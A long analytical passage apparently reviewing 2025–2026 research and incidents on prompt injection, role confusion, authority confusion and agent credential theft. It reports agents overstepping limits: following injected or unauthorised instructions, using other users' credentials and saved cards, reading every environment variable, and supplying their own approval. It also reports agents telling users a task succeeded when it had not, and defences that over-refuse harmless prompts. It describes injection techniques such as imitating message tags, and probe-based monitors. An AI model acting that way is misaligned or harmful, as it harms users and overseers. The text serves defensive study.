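Ye and colleagues then tested whether the probes could predict which instruction a model follows when a system message and a user message conflict. They used 160 such prompts and measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the model followed the user's instruction scores higher than one in which it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ratio of Systemness to Userness reached 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on length. The ratio does help predict the outcome, but it leaves many of the failures unexplained.

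### How far the causal claim holds

Ye and colleagues call role confusion the mechanism behind prompt injection, but their data support a narrower claim. They probed four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters and ran all 1,000 agent trials on the smallest.

The method also assumes that a model represents roles along straight directions in its hidden states, which holds better in some cases than in others. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, an extended write-up by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), reports that every model tested separated user text cleanly from the model's answers, but fewer separated out the reasoning role.

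The probe may still respond to style, even though its training passages used identical wording for every role. The identical wording kept it from learning style during training, but training didn't penalise a direction that happened to respond to both style and tags. A high Userness score could therefore partly reflect style, and not what the model takes the source to be. Ye and colleagues answer that tags, style and written claims about the source all move the same measurement, and that the measurement predicts what the agent does. This is a good reason to take the probes seriously. Edelman and colleagues call the original version "an inconsistent interpretability tool", but they got much better results after changing the training data.

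The results also show only that Userness predicts the success rate, not that it affects it. The researchers changed the text around a command, and both Userness and the success rate changed. The new text might instead have raised the success rate by making the command more prominent or more urgent. A stricter test would keep the text the same and change the model's hidden states directly.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, ran this kind of test on conflicts between system and user instructions. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that followed the system message in only 10% of cases. A probe on the hidden states predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, 17 points better than a prediction from the type and style of the instructions. But on a subset of four conflicts, pushing the hidden states along the direction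 that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to the system message only from 13% to 16%. Pushing them along the average of four narrower probes, which separated the outcomes less well, raised obedience to 53%. A direction that is excellent for reading a model's state can therefore be nearly useless for changing its behaviour. These probes detected which instruction the model would follow, not whom it took to be speaking, so the results do not refute the account by Ye and colleagues, but they do show why that account needs to be tested with an intervention of its own.

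Other evidence suggests that models sometimes recognise an injection as risky and still fail to resist it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues of an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In 47% of the 634 turns in which the agent had received an injection and a probe had detected it, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to guard against it. The web survey by Khodayari and colleagues included a few similar runs, in which a model pointed out the injection and then followed it. A model that describes a passage as risky has probably not mistaken it for an ordinary request from its user.

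Gupta and Tembey also adapted the role probes to two newer open models, with 2,000 attacks on each. Their version, which they describe as exploratory, measured resemblance to system text instead of user text. It distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.82 on one model and 0.80 on the other, and did less well on failed attacks (0.63 and 0.76). These results fit the idea that role confusion accompanies successful attacks. But a measure of how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. Role confusion seems to be part of what happens in a successful injection, but it may not be the part most closely tied to whether the attack succeeds.

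### Frontier models

Outsiders cannot read the hidden states of closed commercial models, so the evidence about them is behavioural. The most useful test is by Edelman and colleagues, because it separates a model's judgement of the source from its judgement of the request. They gave each model the same malicious instructions once from the real user and once inside a tool result that imitated a user's message. Claude Opus 5 followed 28.6% of the instructions when they came from the user and 29.7% when they came from the tool result. Across six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the rate for tool results was between 63% and 104% of the rate for users. Much of the models' resistance was therefore a response to the request itself, and they would have resisted the same request from their own users.

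In a second test, the injected tasks were as harmless as the user's own, so only their source gave the model a reason for suspicion. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%) followed the injected task more than 95% of the time. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker put any text into the tool result, without the filtering that a real tool might apply, so these rates are not estimates of how often attacks succeed in practice. But they show that role confusion persists in models much more capable than the ones Ye and colleagues probed.

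The frontier results also show that style does not govern every model's perception of who is speaking, though it may well dominate in the four models that Ye and colleagues probed. Edelman and colleagues distinguish cues in a message's content, such as its style and meaning, from cues in its structure, meaning the formatting that appears to mark where a message begins. They tested each kind separately by asking models whether a given snippet came from a tool. Misleading structure fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 tended to be fooled more by content than by structure.

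Role confusion can also arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and treats it as a genuine instruction in later turns. This is a problem for an agent that needs a person's approval before it acts, because the agent can end up supplying the approval itself.

### Perceiving roles and memorising attacks

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. With role perception, it recognises that the text is tool output and ignores any instructions in it, however they are phrased. With attack memorisation, it recognises a pattern from its training, such as a request to upload a file of passwords. An accounts assistant with good role perception would disregard every instruction in an invoice. One that had memorised attacks would refuse requests that resemble known frauds, possibly including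 an employee's legitimate request to update a supplier's account.

They argue that current defences rely on memorisation. Their main evidence is that models score almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks but do worse against human attackers, who can rephrase a request until it works. The choice between two mechanisms is probably too simple, because a model might also check whether an action serves the task it was given, which requires neither reading the tags correctly nor memorising attacks. Still, there is direct evidence that some defences learn the wrong thing.

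Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, used harmless prompts to test StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that retrain a model to resist injections. They used open models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families. One test put two unrelated exam questions in a single prompt. The original Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. With StruQ, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6%. With SecAlign, a Mistral model refused 90% of second questions and 1% of first ones. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the models had apparently learned to reject whatever comes late.

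Li and colleagues also tested separate filters that screen text before it reaches a model. A filter from the company ProtectAI rejected 54% of harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, and 24% of the same prompts without those words. The words made less difference to Lakera's filter, which rejected 59% of the prompts with them and 48% without. All these figures measure false alarms on harmless text, and the retrained models are old. The results show that a defence can score well by learning shortcuts, but not that today's commercial models do so.

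More recently, Edelman and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B to withstand misleading content. It then handled new examples of misleading content very well, but its accuracy reached at most 36% on a few kinds of misleading structure and did not improve at all on imitations of its own message format. Training against misleading structure did not help with misleading content. The researchers saw the same pattern in a two-layer toy model, which judged the speaker from nearby content after ordinary training. Training against misleading content made it switch to formatting cues, which were also unreliable because it had not learned to tell real tags from imitations.

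Better training can reduce these shortcuts. Guo and colleagues used a second model to generate new attacks throughout training. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84% to 94%. It also improved on attacks and tasks unlike those in training, so it probably did not just memorise particular wordings. But we can't tell from scores alone whether the model became better at identifying sources or learned a broader set of suspicious patterns. Ye and colleagues suspect the second explanation in a related case. They report that closed frontier models now mostly resist text that imitates their reasoning, but seem to do so by distrusting their own reasoning.

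### Marking the source more strongly

If models lose track of who is speaking, one remedy is to mark the source of text more clearly. The simplest methods change only the prompt. One is spotlighting, the safeguard in the Azure DevOps case. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes another, which keeps changing the separators around untrusted text so that an attacker cannot easily predict them. Neither method requires retraining, but the model still has to follow the marking.

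Other methods train the model to do so. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. SecAlign trains it to prefer responses that carry out the authorised task over those that carry out an injected one. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) describes a later method, MetaSec, which adds a new message role for untrusted data and places the injected instructions at random positions during training. Random placement should make it harder for a model to learn to distrust text because it comes late, the shortcut that Li and colleagues found in the earlier methods.

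A third approach changes how the model represents its input. Ordinary tags mark only the boundaries of a message, so the model has to carry the role information through what may be thousands of tokens. Role embeddings add a learned signal to every token that identifies its role. *Know Thy Enemy* describes one version, ISE, which has separate signals for system text, user text, outside data and the model's output. Edelman and colleagues mention related designs that leave gaps in the numbering of positions between messages, or feed each role to the model as a separate stream. The developers of these designs report better resistance to injection, but according to Edelman and colleagues, none of them tested text that imitates the special tokens around a message, which is the attack that worked on every frontier model.

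*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible, even with such signals, in a model that represents instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. Role embeddings probably do not enforce separation, because the model learns how much weight to give them and may give them too little. Separate streams come closer to enforcing it. The proof does not establish how rare failures could become.

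Edelman and colleagues propose detecting role confusion without changing the model. The software that runs a model always has access to the true source of each token, so it can flag a mismatch if a probe shows that the model represents part of a tool result as user text. Ye and colleagues had left this use of their probes as an open question. Edelman and colleagues trained new probes on imitation conversations filled with random tokens, and these separated clean inputs from successful attacks almost perfectly. At false-alarm rates below 1%, the new probes outperformed probes trained on realistic injections.

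Only a model's developer or a company hosting an open model can run such a check, because it requires access to the model's hidden states. The check may also work less well in other settings than the results suggest. Gupta and Tembey found that the performance of similar detectors can depend heavily on prompt layout, and they cite work in which probes did much worse on datasets they had not been trained on. Finally, the check catches only text that the model attributes to the wrong source. An invoice that the model correctly attributes to the supplier can still persuade the assistant that the supplier's bank details need changing.

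## Confusion over whose authority an agent is using

When the accounts assistant correctly attributes an invoice to a supplier but updates the supplier's bank details because the invoice lists a new account, its mistake is treating the supplier's statement as permission to make the change.

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *AIRGuard*, named this failure authority confusion and gave it a formal definition. Let an action have a type τ, a target *y* and an expected effect *e*. Let *H* be everything the agent has observed so far, and *g* the task together with the policy that governs it. Then:

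Suggested(τ, *y*, *e* | *H*) ⇏ Justified(τ, *y*, *e* | *g*, *H*)

In words, an action that observed content suggests is not thereby an action that the task and policy justify.

### A payee named in an invoice

Here the action is adding a payment to the draft list, the target is the new account, and the effect is that money goes there once the manager releases it. The invoice plainly suggests this payment. The account number is valid and appears where invoices normally list bank accounts. Qin and colleagues argue that a correct value in a tool call and a plausible reason for the call are not enough to authorise it. They criticise defences that only check whether the values come from good evidence, because an address can appear in a trustworthy document and still be an unauthorised recipient.

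Whether the payment is justified depends on *g*. Suppose the firm pays suppliers only at the account on file, and changes that account only after a staff member has phoned the supplier. The assistant then has no authority to use the new number, even if the supplier really has changed banks. It should leave the payment off the list and tell the manager why.

*H* appears on both sides of the definition because what the agent reads matters. The assistant's task is to compare the amount due with the purchase order, so it should take that amount from the invoice. The invoice can therefore properly supply the amount but not the payee, and a single trusted or untrusted label for the whole page cannot express that difference.

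Agents make the same mistake when nobody is attacking, although the definition concerns content that an attacker has influenced. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added hazards to tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. In one kind of task, a person with no authority over the job writes to the user asking to change something the user has already specified, such as where a payment goes. In another, a record contains planted instructions to do something unrelated. When both were present and reached the agent, 16 models followed the person in 46.2% of runs on average and the planted instructions in 19.5%.

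The difference is largest in some of the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 97% of tasks with no hazard, 94% with planted text alone and 46% with the unauthorised request alone. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 91%, 91% and 67%. These models have probably learned to distrust text that looks like an attack, and a note from an acquaintance does not look like one. In about half of the runs where an agent read the note, it made the change and then told the user the task had succeeded.

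I would not read 46% as a rate for agents in general, and the study's design may have raised it. In 195 of the 206 scenarios, Lia and Dipta added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or e-mails, and an agent could reasonably take that to mean the messages mattered. Lia and Dipta also did not measure whom the models treated as the speaker, so role confusion may explain some of the failures.

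Agents with an owner face a similar problem when other people can talk to them. In *Agents of Chaos (2026)*, non-owners asked agents to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private e-mail. The agents complied with most of the requests and disclosed 124 e-mail records. They refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious, which doesn't establish whether the person was entitled to make them.

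### Five layers and two graphs

Applied to the accounts assistant, the five layers of principals that Surapani and colleagues describe look like this.

| Layer | In the accounts example | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Human user | The employee who wants a payment list | Starts the task and is the source of its authority |
| 1. Operator | The firm that deploys the assistant | Chooses tools, credentials and policies, and can forbid what a user requests |
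| 2. Main agent | The assistant that plans the work | Proposes actions, which still need checking |
| 3. Sub-agents | A helper that reads invoices | Works within what the main agent passes on |
| 4. Tool endpoints | The accounts system or a mailbox | Carries out operations and returns text |

The numbering can mislead because it puts the user at the top, whereas the instruction hierarchy that developers train into models ranks the operator's instructions above the user's. The two rankings are consistent if the firm, as operator, sets the limits and the employee, as user, chooses a task within them. The main agent then has at most the authority that the employee has delegated and the firm also allows.

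Surapani and colleagues also separate two graphs that are easy to confuse. The delegation graph records who passed authority to whom. In the accounts example, authority passes from the employee, within the firm's policy, to the main agent, then to the sub-agent and the accounts system. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. In the same example, a supplier's text enters through the accounts system, passes into the model's input and may shape the next tool call, which goes back to the accounts system.

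A tool endpoint is therefore in both graphs. A mailbox, for example, is a target in the delegation graph because the agent needs authority to use it, and a source in the provenance graph because it returns text that strangers wrote. Permission to read the mail does not include permission to follow instructions in it, but a system that records only the delegation graph cannot represent that distinction.

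A check at the moment of a tool call has to use both delegation and provenance. If it uses only delegation, an attacker's text can still direct the agent to do anything within its scope, such as draft a payment against a fake invoice. A check based on provenance alone may approve an honest request from an employee who has no right to make it.

A graph of who delegated authority to whom is much easier to draw than a graph of what influenced each action. Once a model has read an invoice, that invoice may have influenced every later call to some degree. A rule that blocked every action the invoice might have influenced would stop an assistant from even drafting a list of payments.

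### A delegation chain

Suppose the employee asks for this week's payment list, and the main agent gives the reading to a sub-agent, which calls the accounts system. If S₀ is the employee's authority and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are what the main agent, the sub-agent and the single service request carry, each should fit inside the one before:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ S₃

Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation. The table shows what it would look like here, and what happens under two common shortcuts.

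| Step | What the task justifies | If the employee's token passes down the chain | If everyone uses one service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Read this week's invoices and their orders, record matches, draft one list | Everything the employee may do | All ten operations, whoever is asking |
| Sub-agent | Read this week's invoices | Everything the employee may do | All ten operations, whoever is asking |
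| Accounts system receives | One read request, tied to this employee and task | A request that looks like the employee's own | A request from "the assistant", with no employee named |

An inherited token carries the employee's identity but doesn't restrict the sub-agent to its task. The sub-agent only needs to read, yet it can do whatever the employee can, and the accounts system cannot tell the two apart. A shared service account usually removes both the employee's identity and the limits on what the agent can do for that employee. A clerk whose own login cannot release payments could ask the assistant to release one, and the accounts system would allow it because the assistant has permission.

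Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a limit on authority is lost when one agent delegates to another. A user asks a main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message contains text that calls for a payment. The main agent passes this on to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the payment goes through because the sub-agent has a valid credential. The main agent may well have suffered from role confusion when it read the message, but the sub-agent did not, because it received a real request from the agent it works for. Nothing in that request showed that a stranger's e-mail had prompted it.

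An agent's authority can also become too broad over time. A token may remain valid after the task it was issued for has ended, and a call that was proper as the first step may be improper as the fiftieth if the user has since changed the instructions. Limiting each call separately also does not control what an agent can learn by combining the results. An assistant allowed to read a calendar, a location history and a mailbox can infer relationships that none of the three reveals on its own.

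After something goes wrong, the missing identity makes it hard to identify who was responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* describes an organisation that has identified the agent at fault but cannot trace it to an accountable person, because several people share the service account or the records do not show whom the agent was serving on each task. *AI Identity (2026)* reports that a tool call under the Model Context Protocol carries no verifiable link to the consent or policy decision behind it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

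Shared memory can mix up users in the same way. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also used AppWorld, storing the past logins of 99 simulated users in one memory. In the main configuration, a search of that memory returned another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. Agents rarely acted on these credentials. DeepSeek's model did so in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in 3 of 60 with another.

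So and colleagues built a deliberately risky test to find out when agents would misuse a credential. They replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login, worded as the user's record. Each of seven models then used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs (80–94%). When the user's own login was also present, misuse almost vanished in the two models tested this way. The high rates therefore come from a corner case, and the researchers say they do not estimate how often this happens in deployed systems.

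Their most useful result is that naming the credential's owner in the notes cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. The comparison covered both sets of tasks, and the notes differed only in that detail. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials, tried on the riskier records, did much less, reducing misuse from 31 to 13 of 35 runs in one model and from 31 to 25 in another.

However, the label is not a security control. When the researchers wrote the requester's name beside the other person's login, two models used that login in 32 and 30 of 35 runs in one format. The owner's name has to come from an authenticated session, and the researchers still want each user's memory kept separate. Ordinary tests of task success can miss the problem. In 29 runs the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using someone else's account, and in one of them it bought the requested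 earbuds with that person's saved card.

### Meta's support tool and Claude for Chrome

On 31 May 2026, Meta discovered that outsiders were using an AI-assisted support tool to take over Instagram accounts. The tool helped people who were locked out, and could have a password reset link sent by e-mail. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system failed to check that the e-mail address belonged to the account, so it sent links for other people's accounts to addresses the attackers supplied. An attacker could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

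The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April, about six weeks before Meta found it. Meta calls its figure for Nebraska an upper bound because some of the logins may have been made by the account owners. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that intruders briefly defaced accounts including those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

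In its letter, Meta maintains that the tool itself "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. The Stack Overflow blog essay *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* calls the incident a confused deputy, and the description fits because the support system had the power to reset passwords and used it for people who had no right to the accounts. This did not require a mistake about message roles, since the requests really did come from the person in the chat. The system failed to establish whether that person owned the account, which a model cannot reliably work out from what the person types.

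The second case involves Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which can act on websites where its user is logged in. In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed that the extension did not check whether a click came from its user (The Hacker News, 2026). Another extension with access to Claude's website could imitate a click and start one of nine preset tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

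In the default mode, the user had to approve the task before it read anything, but in the mode that lets Claude act without asking, the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the automatic mode. The flaw was present whichever Claude model the user selected, because it was in the extension. The model received one of the product's own prompts through the channel normally used for the user's requests, so even perfect role perception would not have revealed the forgery.

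Anthropic had created the list of nine tasks to restrict what outside software could start, after an earlier report of a related flaw. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that this limited the available requests but did not establish who was making them. Manifold reported the remaining problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day and closed the report, saying that the earlier one already covered the underlying issue and was still open. The Hacker News inspected the current version and found the flaw still unpatched as of 14 July.

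### Is this just access control?

Both cases support the objection that authority confusion is an old failure under a new name. Meta planned to fix its tool by comparing the e-mail address with the one on file, and Manifold proposed that the extension reject simulated clicks. Neither fix involves a language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats untraceable agents as a control gap that mature standards can already close, and Surapani and colleagues admit that none of the individual principles in their framework is new.

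In a demonstration, the security firm Quarkslab built a medical assistant whose record-fetching tool accepted whatever patient number the model supplied, so a logged-in patient could get someone else's history by asking. A stricter system prompt stopped the direct request, but an indirect injection got around it. Quarkslab then changed the tool to take the patient's identity from the login session, and the attack failed because the model no longer had any influence over whose record the tool fetched.

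I think the objection is right about all three systems, so a firm should make these repairs before addressing subtler problems. But Quarkslab's repair works because the rule is simple. A patient may see only their own record, and the server can already identify the logged-in user. Suppose an accounts manager who is entitled to change suppliers' bank details asks the assistant for a payment list. If an invoice leads the assistant to propose such a change, a check on the manager's session will approve it, even though the manager did not ask for it. The only record of what the manager asked for is a sentence in English.

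Surapani and colleagues call the missing piece an authorization envelope, a machine-checkable statement of the operations, objects, recipients, time limit and further delegation that a task allows. A request to "triage these tickets" specifies almost none of this, so either the user or a model has to fill in the rest. Leaving it to the user makes delegating the task more work, while a model may authorize more than the task needs.

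They also identify three differences from Hardy's compiler. The component that decides is probabilistic and depends on its prompt, authority is spread across several people and programs, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit call. To me the spread of authority matters most in practice, because agents often pass tasks to each other in prose. Conventional software can pass a read-only limit between programs in a fixed field, but an agent that summarises a task for its sub-agent can leave the limit out.

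The Stack Overflow essay adds that organisations never wrote down many of their rules because they relied on staff to notice odd requests. It suggests that a human support worker would have refused to redirect a celebrity's recovery e-mail. That is speculation, and plenty of fraud works by persuading support staff. Still, an organisation that replaces those staff with an agent has to work out which of their unwritten checks it relied on.

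People can also tell an assistant, in ordinary language, to act on outside content, so a simple ban on doing so does not work. An employee can tell the assistant to pay the rent that the landlord's e-mail asks for, which gives the e-mail some authority. If the e-mail also lists a new bank account, the employee probably meant to authorise the amount but not the account. A check outside the model can enforce that distinction only if the firm already has a rule about new accounts or the assistant asks the employee.

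## Credential theft and credentials that carry less authority

Someone who copies the assistant's token can call the accounts system directly, bypassing any rule about new bank accounts in the assistant's own software. People call this credential theft, but they often use the same term for two other events that need different defences.

| Event | In the accounts example | Part the model's judgement plays |
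|---|---|---|
| Theft: an outsider steals the agent's credential and acts as the agent | Someone copies the assistant's token from a backup and uses it to change bank details | None, because the model never sees the request |
| Disclosure: someone induces the agent to reveal a secret it can read | Text in an invoice leads the assistant to put its token in an e-mail | Some, because the model may refuse |
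| Borrowing: the agent picks up a credential meant for another purpose and uses it | The assistant cannot open a purchase order, finds an administrator's password in an old script and logs in with it | A great deal, and there may be no attacker |

Disclosure often leads to theft. Once an attacker has a token, it no longer matters how well the model behaves. The Copilot CLI attack that Heaton described was a disclosure in which a web page led a coding agent to send off a file of passwords. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes a more unusual version, in which malware already running on developers' computers looked for installed coding agents and had them search the disk for files likely to contain secrets. A model that refused would have made this harder, but the malware could presumably have searched the disk itself.

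Whether an agent borrows a credential depends most on the model, which has to detect that a working login belongs to someone else, as in the tests by So and colleagues.

### Why possession is enough

Many agent credentials are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A program attaches the token to each request, and the service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the operation, but not who sent it. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a static API key, a long-lived password for programs. A service that receives one cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked copy or from an agent following an injected instruction.

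OAuth tokens are better in some respects. OAuth is a standard that lets someone give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing a password. The person approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and the service receives an access token that covers them. It often also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. But an ordinary access token is still a bearer token, meaning anyone who holds it can use it, and a thief who also has the refresh token may be able to keep getting new access tokens.

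### Scope multiplied by lifetime

A rough way to compare two tokens is to multiply the number of operations each permits by how long it lasts:

Exposure = operations × lifetime

Suppose the firm gives the accounts assistant one token that permits all ten operations for 90 days, or 129,600 minutes. Its exposure is 1,296,000 operation-minutes. A token that permits only reading invoices, for ten minutes, has an exposure of 10 operation-minutes. The first exposure is 129,600 times the second, and the difference in lifetime accounts for a factor of 12,960, while the difference in scope accounts for a factor of only 10.

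Scope still matters, because the count gives no more weight to releasing a payment than to opening an invoice, or to reading every invoice than to reading one. A thief who can release payments may need the token for only a minute.

The measure also leaves out how likely a theft is, how soon anyone would notice, whether the thief can renew the token, and how many other tokens are in the same place. It doesn't account for changes in scope either. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's reach can grow without any change to its code, for example when someone connects a new tool.

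### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, an intruder used tokens belonging to an AI chat agent to copy customer records from many companies at once. The agent, Drift, is made by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies put it on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift used an OAuth token for each connection.

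According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which reports the security firm Mandiant's findings, the intruder first had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and used GitHub tokens to look for further secrets. They then got into the Amazon cloud systems of Drift, the chat agent, and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted at the time that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or Drift's systems, or why the company kept the tokens there.

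*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what followed. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data, including accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google believes their main aim was to collect credentials. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active token for the Drift application.

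Eight days later, Google reported that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's e-mail connection to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. The tokens worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so they could not open any other mailbox in the same company.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, The Hacker News counted 22 that had publicly confirmed an impact. Neither figure counts only the companies that lost data.

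Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reported that the intruder used the Drift connection's credential to log in to its Salesforce records on 12 August, then spent two days studying how the company handled support. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job, although other logs survived. Customers had pasted secrets into some of the cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem on 23 August, six days after the export.

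A ten-minute access token would have lasted long enough for that export, but the intruder would have needed a new one for each visit during the five days of preparation. According to The Hacker News, the intruder had also stolen refresh tokens, which are used to obtain new access tokens. Shorter-lived access tokens might therefore have made little difference until somebody revoked the refresh tokens too.

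The case also shows a weakness of bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of IP addresses, and that they should treat successful connections from any other address as suspect. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's records from other addresses, and the credential still worked.

None of these accounts suggests that anyone tricked the chat agent, and a better model would not have helped. In Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, the Google analyst Tyler McLellan says that attackers used a single token stolen from Salesloft to access the tokens of any organisation connected to Drift. Each customer's exposure depended on what it had connected to Drift. The security company Sophos (2025), which had not connected Drift directly to Salesforce,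 reported a much lower risk to its customers' data.

The type of credential also affected the clean-up. Salesloft could invalidate the affected OAuth tokens centrally by changing its own keys. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each service.

### Secrets exposed without an attacker

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *'I leaked secrets'* on 22 November that a coding assistant had exposed live production passwords and HR tokens during a routine code review. The assistant could not find a configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs can read and where developers often keep passwords. It also read entire configuration files repeatedly over ten sessions. Udinmwen attributes this to agents having no institutional memory and ignoring past warnings.

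This incident most resembles a disclosure, except that nobody had asked for the secrets. The model's judgement was a direct cause, because it responded to an ordinary obstacle by reading everything when it needed only one file. But this exposed the passwords only because the model had access to them. Reading a password also copies it into the model's input. Part of this account comes from the assistant's own admission, which is weaker evidence than a log.

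A second case that month resulted from a convenience feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rather than from a model's misjudgement. The agent asks for approval before it runs most commands, and the user can tell it not to ask again. toolpotion (2026), in *AI 寫程式的代理人把密碼 commit 進 repo*, explains that the program then saves a rule in a settings file, which may contain the whole command, including any password in it. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 secrets leaked this way in 1,994 repositories.

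The file is supposed to stay on the developer's computer. Claude Code sets Git, the program that tracks changes to a project, to ignore it. But that setting applies only to one computer and has no effect on a file that someone has already added to the project. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file in public repositories. About 1% (1,122) contained at least one secret, and more than a third of those gave direct access to a database. Gitleaks, a program that scans code for secrets, caught only 564 of the 1,122. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 secrets in older versions of projects, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts.

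*The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, from bdtechtalks, points out that the agent was working as designed. A developer approved a command containing a password, and ordinary software saved the command in the repository. Anyone who can read the repository can then use the password without going through a model that might refuse.

Developers also give agents secrets on purpose. Radware's *The New .env* examined live keys in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a key in these files, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Radware concludes that developers paste keys into these files to make the agent work. An agent normally reads its instruction file as part of its input, so a prompt injection could get it to reveal the key.

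The numbers across GitHub are much larger. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) summarises a report by the security company GitGuardian, which counted nearly 29 million exposed secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Code changes made with AI assistance leaked secrets at twice the rate of changes made by human developers. That comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the tools from the habits of the people who choose to use them.

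### Five countermeasures

Several of the main countermeasures are standards that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes as numbered documents called RFCs. The table shows how each countermeasure affects each event.

| Countermeasure | Theft | Disclosure | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | Limits how long a stolen copy works | Limits how long a revealed token works | Leaves fewer working tokens to find |
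| Tokens for one service (RFC 8707) | Confines the thief to that service | Confines the recipient to that service | Stops use at any other service |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Reduces what a sub-agent's token can do | Reduces what a sub-agent can give away | Lets a sub-agent work without the user's full token |
| Tokens bound to their holder (RFC 9449) | Stops it unless the thief also gets the key | Stops use of the token if the agent cannot reveal the key | Stops it unless the agent can use the other holder's key |
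| Credential broker | Moves the long-lived secrets to the broker, which thieves may then attack | Stops it for secrets that never reach the agent | Stops it for secrets that never reach the agent |

Short-lived tokens help most when a copy is found long after the token was issued, in a backup, a log or a public repository. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked* reports GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the secrets it first detected in 2022 still worked in 2025. An expiry date would have disabled them even if their owners did nothing.

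An agent still needs some credential to request its first token, and if that credential is powerful and long-lived, the firm has gained little. Surapani and colleagues recommend using the starting credential only to prove which program is running, and granting permission to act later, after checking the user, the policy and the request.

RFC 8707 lets a program name the service it wants a token for. The issuer limits the token to that service, and other services should reject it. If the accounts assistant revealed its mailbox token, nobody could use it to change a supplier's bank details in the accounts system. This limit is useful for agents because they often connect to outside tool servers, and a malicious server that received a general token could try it elsewhere. The limit would have done little against the main Drift thefts, because the intruder used the Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

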